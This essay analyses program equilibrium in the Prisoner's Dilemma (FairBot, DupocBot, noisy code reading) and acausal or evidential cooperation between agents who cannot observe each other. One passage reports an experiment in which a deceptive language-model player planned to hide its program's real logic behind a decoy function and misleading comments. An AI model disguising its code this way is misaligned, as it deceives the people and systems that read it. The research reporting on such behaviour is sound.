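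PrudentBot originally required a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. No such proof exists for FairBot, because it cooperates with that defector with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changed PrudentBot to accept a proof that the opponent defects with probability at least θ, which FairBot satisfies when θ is at most 1−ε. With ε = 0.05, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.95 cooperates with FairBot. One with θ = 0.99 defects and earns 0.15 on average, while FairBot loses 0.05. Two programs designed to be robust can therefore fail to cooperate even when they read each other perfectly.

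Every pair that cooperates is in equilibrium because no program can earn more than 2 against any of the four. The note mostly leaves out limits on proof length, which matter more for PrudentBot than for DupocBot.

### Where the argument needs correct source code

Step 1 assumes that DupocBot has FairBot's real text. Step 2 assumes that FairBot runs DupocBot's real text and reads the result correctly. The following calculations, which are not from the literature, show what happens if both programs have the real texts but FairBot sometimes misreads the result. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and FairBot misreads a simulated action with probability η = 0.01. The outcome depends on whether DupocBot's proofs allow for this error.

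If they don't, DupocBot proves that an error-free FairBot would cooperate, and therefore cooperates. The real FairBot cooperates in 99.1% of games, which gives DupocBot 1.97 and FairBot 2.01. Both scores are higher than the 1.85 that FairBots earn against each other, because DupocBot runs no simulations and FairBot needs at most one reading against it.

But this DupocBot is easy to exploit. A player could submit a program that simulates an unconditional cooperator 300 times and defects if it ever reads a defection. Without errors, this program would always cooperate, and DupocBot can prove it. In practice, the program misreads at least one of the 300 simulations in 95% of games, so it usually defects and earns 2.95.

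If DupocBot's proofs do allow for misreading, it cannot prove that FairBot is certain to cooperate, because that is no longer true. DupocBot therefore always defects at every positive error rate. It earns 0.33 on average and FairBot loses 0.11.

DupocBot can avoid the collapse by requiring only a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.99. The four steps then work again, because FairBot cooperates in 99.1% of games if DupocBot cooperates. In general, the required probability can be at most 1 − (1−ε)η. An opponent can exploit the lower standard by defecting in 1% of games, but this earns it an average of only 2.01. The program with 300 simulations no longer passes.

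### Five programs and three tests

The table shows the average payoff to each of five programs against three opponents, using the same payoffs and examples as earlier sections. The rewritten cooperator follows the same rule as the program in that row, but in different words. The misread copy has the same text as that program, and both make reading errors. There are no reading errors in the tests against the rewritten cooperator and the unconditional defector, except in the similarity score, which is always noisy.

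| Program | Rewritten cooperator | Misread copy | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match program | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Similarity threshold | 2 if the score compares conduct, 0 if it compares text | 2 | 0 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 2 | 1.85 | −0.10 |
| Forgiving FairBot | 2 | 1.99 | −0.66 |
| DupocBot | 2 if it finds a proof | 1.81 | 0 |

The programs make different kinds of errors, so the payoffs for misread copies don't show which program is better.

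- **Exact-match program.** It defects against any other wording. The 0.74 comes from the earlier example of two 1,000-character copies. It never mistakes a correctly read defector for a copy.
- **Similarity threshold.** A threshold of 1 absorbs errors of up to 1, so copies always cooperate. A score based on conduct puts a rewritten program at distance 0. A score based on text may put it at a distance above 1, in which case both programs defect. A program that always defects is also too far away to pass.
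- **ε-grounded FairBot.** Wording makes no difference to a simulation. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, misreadings accumulate along the chain. It cooperates outright with a defector in 10% of games.
- **Forgiving FairBot.** With g = 0.62, it ignores most of the defections it reads, so few misreadings affect its final move. It also ignores most of a real defector's defections.
- **DupocBot.** A proof can cover any wording if it fits within the length limit. The 1.81 comes from the earlier example in which only 100 characters matter. No sound proof shows that a defector cooperates.

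### What tolerance costs

The similarity program has the best row in the table if its score compares conduct, but it still rejects cooperators whose rule differs from its own. Suppose a program with a threshold of 1 meets a stranger with a threshold of 2, which makes the stranger more willing to cooperate. The distance between them is 1, so with errors of up to 1, each reads a number between 1 and 2. The stranger always cooperates and gets −1, while the first program always defects and gets 3.

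The first player could raise the threshold to 2 to accept such strangers, but the opponent could then submit a threshold of 1 and earn 3. A threshold of 1.5 is also too tolerant, because the best reply is again a threshold of 1, which cooperates half the time and earns 2.5. Absorbing the noise requires a threshold of 1, the largest possible error. Any higher threshold lets a defector exploit the program, so the equilibrium thresholds go no higher.

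Forgiveness has a similar drawback. It raises FairBot's payoff against a misread copy by 0.14 but increases its loss to a defector by about 0.56. If every opponent is either a copy or an unconditional defector, forgiveness raises FairBot's average payoff only when fewer than about one in five opponents are defectors.

Comparing texts does less harm when it supplements simulation than when cooperation depends on it. Filan suggested a program that cooperates if it recognises its own text and otherwise acts as a FairBot. If the comparison is reliable, two copies earn 2 each and are in equilibrium, like the FairBots that a compiler recognises.

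Two copies can be in equilibrium even when the comparison is unreliable. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, that each run recognises its own text only 37% of the time, as in the 1,000-character example, and that misprints affect the comparison but not the simulation. By direct calculation, two copies then earn 1.974 each, and a player who switched to always cooperating would earn 1.973, so the pair is still an equilibrium, though only just. Filan conceded that the check would achieve little if the other author had added some spaces. Two versions with different wording earn 1.85 each, like ordinary FairBots, and are not in equilibrium.

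### Programs written by language models

Experiments with language models offer some evidence of how programs treat unfamiliar code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3, working without coordination, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without requiring identical text. The programs played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could search each other's code for words and patterns. Over ten repetitions, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both had cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

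Exact-match programs with different texts would have defected in every round, so this is an improvement. But reading the code may have contributed little to the cooperation. The instructions for writing the programs recommended considering cooperation at the start and suggested tit for tat as a fallback, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate without reading any code. The same model wrote both programs from the same instructions, so these opponents were less unfamiliar than programs by different people would be. One suggested check was to count how often the opponent's code mentions cooperating and defecting. A defector can defeat this check by adding the right words, as happened in an early tournament.

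Besides the copies of Kimi-K2 that could use deception, the repeated-game experiments included copies that simply maximised their score and copies that maximised it as cooperatively as possible. Each pairing had ten runs, and in each run the models wrote new programs ten times. A model first described its strategy in words, then wrote it in Python. The program received the opponent's current code and could analyse it during play. The programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players on a grid can take each other's coins.

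The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards. The models instead adapted their strategies between rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards simple variants of tit for tat. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative type, which the other two moderately exploited. In simulated populations, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix, while the plain score-maximisers always took over in the Coin Game.

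One deceptive model planned to disguise a Coin Game program that looked one move ahead by adding a decoy function and comments describing the program as a simple greedy rule. The finished program looked ahead but contained neither. If the model had carried out its plan, a reader who trusted names and comments would have misjudged the program even with an exact copy of its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency among the limitations of their work. Every program received its opponent's exact code, so the experiments test how programs cope with diverse opponents, not with misreading them. To test misreading, researchers would have to change or delete parts of the code before the programs received it. This might make little difference in a repeated game, where these programs came to rely on past moves, but could matter much more in a one-shot game, where the code is their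 only evidence.

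## Whether the results extend to agents who cannot inspect each other at all

Some agents may never exchange a signal. Ada and Ben, for example, might live so far apart that nothing either does can affect the other's region. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) points out that each may still care about what happens in the other's region. Ada might care only about reducing suffering but live where little is left to reduce. Ben might care only about art but live among suffering that he could easily relieve. Both would gain if each served the other's goal, but each does better by serving only their own, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation in such a case is called acausal trade, and each agent has to rely solely on its own model of the other.

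### When the reading no longer depends on the program

We can approach this case by making inspection noisier until it gives no information. If Ben's program copies a noisy reading of Ada's move, she does better to defect when more than a third of readings are wrong, even if the readings still carry some information. When half are wrong, a reading is no better than a coin toss and responsiveness is 0.

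Cooperation declines more gradually when readings are missing than when they are false. Two exact-match programs stay in equilibrium however rarely they read each other, but their payoff shrinks as readings become rarer. If they can never read each other, they always defect. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, the players are then back in the original dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

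This argument is about whether Ben's prediction depends on Ada's choice, rather than how accurate it is. Suppose 95% of agents in Ada's position defect, and Ben knows it. If he predicts that she will defect, he has a 95% chance of being right, but he would make the same prediction if she were about to cooperate, so his responsiveness is 0. It would still be 0 if he used a far more detailed model of Ada but would have built the same one whatever she chose. On this view, acausal trade is not a weak form of program equilibrium, because it lacks the dependence that made cooperation worthwhile.

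### Dependence without a channel

Defenders of acausal cooperation reply that Ben's choice can depend on Ada's without any signal between them. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, called cooperation of this kind *superrationality*. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each person who answers C earns $2 for each of the other 19, and each person who answers D gets $5. Answering D earns a person more whatever the others do, but everybody gets $38 if all answer C and $5 if all answer D.

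The letter also says that all the recipients are highly rational. Hofstadter reasoned that if the problem has one rational answer, they will all find it and so answer alike. The only possible outcomes are then that everyone chooses C or everyone chooses D, and the first is better. He compared the recipients to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it.

Shared rationality does not by itself show that C is the rational answer, since a game theorist can agree that rational players will all answer alike and still hold that they will answer D, because D is dominant. Oesterheld therefore prefers to argue from similarity. If all 20 people are exact copies of each other, in identical surroundings, and they decide deterministically, no two of them can answer differently. Small differences, such as a forgotten childhood memory or a different font in the letter,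 would hardly weaken this connection. Larger ones would, and he doubts that similarity is often this strong in practice.

Oesterheld distinguishes superrationality from a narrower sense of acausal trade, in which agents model each other explicitly, for example by knowing each other's source code. Each then tries to cooperate if and only if the other does, which creates the regress that FairBot and DupocBot avoid. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sees no principled distinction between the two. An agent that relies on similarity still has to predict what a similar but not identical agent would do, while that agent is trying to predict the same about it.

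### The correlation condition

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected payoff, given that the agent takes it. Ada's own choice can therefore count as evidence about Ben's, and she should cooperate when

b × (P(Ben cooperates | Ada cooperates) − P(Ben cooperates | Ada defects)) ≥ c.

Oesterheld derives essentially the same condition. In his example, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, so the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the cost.

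The condition has the same form as the one for noisy inspection, and with the running payoffs it has the same threshold of 1/3. But the difference between the two probabilities here measures how much Ada learns about Ben from her own decision, whereas in a program game it measures how much a player changes the opponent's action by submitting a different program.

To illustrate the condition, suppose Ben's model tracks Ada's choice with probability t, and when it does, he makes the same choice. Otherwise he acts on a fixed guess and cooperates half the time. These figures do not come from the literature.

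| | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ben cooperates if Ada does | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Chance that Ben cooperates if Ada defects | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Ada's expected payoff from cooperating | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Ada's expected payoff from defecting | 1.20 | 0.75 |

An evidential reasoner defects at 0.2, because cooperating would lower her expected payoff by 0.4, and cooperates at 0.5, because doing so raises her expected payoff by 0.5. These differences don't depend on how often Ben cooperates when he is guessing.

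At t = 0.5, Ben tracks Ada's choice half the time, but his action matches hers in 75% of cases because his guesses are sometimes right too. If it matched hers only half the time, whichever action she took, she would learn nothing about him from her choice. In this example, the threshold of 1/3 corresponds to a match in two cases out of three.

Treutlein models partial similarity as uncertainty about whether another agent uses an equivalent decision procedure. If the other agent does not, its actions are independent of one's own. In a two-player dilemma, if agents with equivalent procedures always act alike, the difference in the condition is the probability that Ben's procedure is equivalent to Ada's. Ada therefore has to be at least one-third confident that it is.

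A weaker connection is enough to make cooperation worthwhile when one decision is evidence about many agents. In the game with 20 letters, a player who answers C gives up $5, and the other 19 can give that player $38 in total. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if it makes each of them at least about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate (5/38). A tracking probability of 0.2 is too low for Ada and Ben but would be enough here. Oesterheld extends this argument to a universe with vast numbers of agents. If a billion of them are correlated with Ada, and her cooperation makes each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators, even if most other agents are not correlated with her. He thinks the argument has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

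### Beliefs about a defection that never happens

Treutlein builds the condition into the *dependency equilibrium*, an equilibrium concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The players share a joint belief about what all of them will do. Each action's expected payoff is calculated conditional on the player taking that action, and any action a player might take must have an expected payoff at least as high as that of every alternative.

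If Ada and Ben are both certain to cooperate, the probability that Ben cooperates given that Ada defects is undefined, because she never defects. Spohn's definition gives every action at least a small probability, then lets the probabilities of the unused actions shrink to zero. The resulting conditional probability depends on how the small probabilities are arranged. For example, suppose Ada and Ben each have a 1% chance of defecting.

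| If Ada defects, the chance that Ben also defects | Ada's payoff from cooperating | Ada's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent choices) | 1.97 | 2.97 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 2.40 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 |

In every row, each agent cooperates 99% of the time, so the agents cannot infer which row they are in from how often they cooperate. Cooperation is rational for an evidential reasoner only in the last two rows.

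Treutlein proves that if the choices stay independent all the way to the limit, only the equilibria of the original game remain, even for superrational players. The discontinuity argument is therefore right that cooperation requires dependence between the agents' choices. Its opponents deny only that this dependence must come from one agent observing the other.

When dependence is allowed, the concept of dependency equilibrium rules out very little. Treutlein generalises a result of Spohn's to show that a combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if every player does at least as well under it as in an ordinary equilibrium. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. The definition requires only that some suitable pattern of beliefs exists, not that the players have good reason to hold it. Treutlein also thinks it is too restrictive to assume that all players share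 the same belief unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation has produced it, and Ada and Ben do not interact repeatedly.

### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action causes. Ada's choice has no effect on Ben's, so she should treat his chance of cooperating as fixed. Defecting is then better by 1 whatever that chance is, even if Ben is her exact copy.

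The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if and only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since their contents can no longer change, while evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed one. According to Fourny (2017), taking both boxes is consistent with the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that players choose independently, while taking one belongs to a different paradigm. In a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% favoured two boxes and 20% one. Oesterheld notes that specialists in decision theory were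 especially likely to favour two, though he finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

A common objection to evidential reasoning uses medical examples. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses, which kill 89% of carriers who chew and 99% of carriers who do not. But because most chewers are carriers, people who chew gum die far more often than people who do not. Someone who reasoned from this correlation would, it seems, give up a habit that protects them, and cooperating with a similar agent might be the same mistake.

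Oesterheld gives two replies. First, the gene affects a person's choice from outside, whereas Ada's and Ben's choices are connected because their reasoning is alike. Several theories treat these cases differently, recommending chewing gum in the first and cooperating in the second. Second, the gene presumably works through a craving. A person who reads the study and then decides by calculation may learn nothing more about the gene from the decision, so even evidential decision theory may recommend the gum.

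Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, is designed to draw this distinction. An agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and asks what would follow if that procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. A different output would not change anyone's genes. If Ben runs Ada's procedure, however, her cooperation implies his, so the difference in the condition is 1.

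The theory is harder to apply if Ben's procedure only resembles Ada's. Applying it then requires an account of how one procedure's output bears on the other's, and Oesterheld acknowledges that decision theory has no agreed, formalised solution from which to derive such an account. The source of the connection is also disputed. Treutlein notes that Spohn explains such dependence by earlier causal contact, which distant agents have never had. Their connection would have to be a logical relation between their procedures, or the similarity itself would have to count as a kind of common cause.

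### Whether the other agent's model varies with the choice

Ada should defect if Ben's model of her is only a fixed guess, even if she is an evidential reasoner. Oesterheld's general rule for such cases is that acting for a particular reason gives an agent no evidence about agents who do not know or care about that reason. If Ada cooperates because the argument for superrationality persuades her, and Ben finds that argument ridiculous, she learns nothing about him from her own choice. She learns something only if he has considered a similar argument and responds to it in a similar way.

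This suggests the objection that Ada may be correlated only with near-copies of herself, who probably share her goals and so have nothing to trade. An example of Treutlein's shows how much shared goals matter. Each agent has one of two goals with equal probability. Cooperating contributes 2 to both goals, while acting selfishly contributes 3 to the agent's own goal and nothing to the other. If two agents' choices are perfectly correlated, each can expect 4 from cooperation and 4.5 from selfishness, because the other may share its goal. With ten such agents, by the same calculation, each can expect 20 from cooperation and 16.5 from selfishness.

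Oesterheld replies that agents can reason in the same way while wanting different things. He cites Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have very different values. Judging how similar two people are remains hard. In the interview with Filan, he gives the example of two brothers with a similar upbringing, and contrasts people with computer programs, for which playing against a copy is quite normal.

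The correlation could also be negative, so that Ben would be more likely to defect if Ada cooperated. Oesterheld considers this implausible, since learning that one agent cooperates would normally raise one's estimate of how many others do. He adds that widespread negative correlation is impossible in a large group. If one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, the first and third always act alike. This argument doesn't apply if Ada and Ben are the only agents, because two agents can always act in opposite ways.

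More fundamentally, Ada can't settle her beliefs about Ben before she chooses. What he does if she cooperates depends on what he expects of her, which depends on how she would respond to him. Treutlein argues that such an agent already has to make choices while forming the beliefs its decision is supposed to rest on. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, gave this as one reason he doubted that the idea has practical implications for humans. Treutlein replies that people need some beliefs about other agents even without a full solution, and can try to improve their guesses. But in the two-player dilemma the guess has to be fairly precise, because the right choice changes between 0.2 and 0.5, and nobody has a method for deriving the number.

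### Defecting while the other agent expects cooperation

If Ben's model of Ada is a fixed guess that she will cooperate, and he cooperates because of it, she earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Critics ask why she couldn't also gain by defecting when his model tracks her, by reasoning like a cooperator until the last moment and then defecting.

Oesterheld answers with the example of Dennis, who wants everybody to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to follow a rule that favours him. If they reason as he does, each will make an exception for themselves, and all of them will defect. An agent also gains nothing by cooperating half-heartedly or only for show, because similar agents will do the same.

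This answer works only if the correlation extends to the agents' final choices. Suppose, with t = 0.5 as before, that Ben's model tracks what Ada plans to do but misses any later change of mind. If she plans to cooperate and then defects, she earns 2.25 on average, compared with 1.25 if she keeps to the plan. If Ben makes the same late switch whenever his choice tracks hers, she earns only 0.75. Exact copies in identical situations must switch together, but agents who merely think alike about the general argument may not.

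Oesterheld argues that self-modification would not help Ada either. She might modify herself to do the opposite of whatever the others do, hoping that her defection would then go with their cooperation. If her choices were uncorrelated with theirs beforehand, this would achieve no more than defecting directly. If they were positively correlated, the others would probably modify themselves in the same way.

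### What binds the response

A submitted program has to carry out the reply in its text, but Ada is still free not to cooperate after she works out what Ben will do. Knowing what he will do can also remove her reason to cooperate.

Oesterheld illustrates the problem by adding a postal worker to the 20-letter game. The postal worker predicts the answers almost perfectly and tells each player what the others will do. A player who hears that 18 of the other 19 will defect gets $7 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. A player who hears that all 19 will cooperate gets $43 by defecting and $38 by cooperating. In both cases the player's own choice no longer provides evidence about the others, so an evidential reasoner defects. Since all the players hear such predictions, the information leaves them worse off.

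In program games, by contrast, accurate reading helps cooperation. A program can predict exactly what its opponent will do and still cooperate, because the opponent's action depends on what the program would do in reply. More information can end evidential cooperation, so it isn't just the form that cooperation in program games takes when inspection is very poor.

Even a causal reasoner would make a binding commitment to cooperate if it could do so early enough. Suppose an agent learns that somebody will copy it tonight and make it play against the copies tomorrow. If it commits itself today, much as a player does by submitting a program, it causes all its copies to cooperate too. But Oesterheld notes that such a commitment does not cover agents who are not copied from the agent's future self, so Ada cannot use one to influence Ben.

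Updateless decision theory is meant to provide the missing commitment. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to do before it received its information. In the postal worker's game, it cooperates whatever prediction it hears, because players who all reason this way get $38 each. A causal reasoner would object that the player is giving up $5 when the others' answers are already settled. The theory's defenders reply that players who accept this objection end up with less money.

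An updateless disposition fixes Ada's reply but, unlike a program's text, doesn't show it to Ben. He has to infer it from his model of her, and she should cooperate only if she thinks he would have inferred something sufficiently different if she were a defector.
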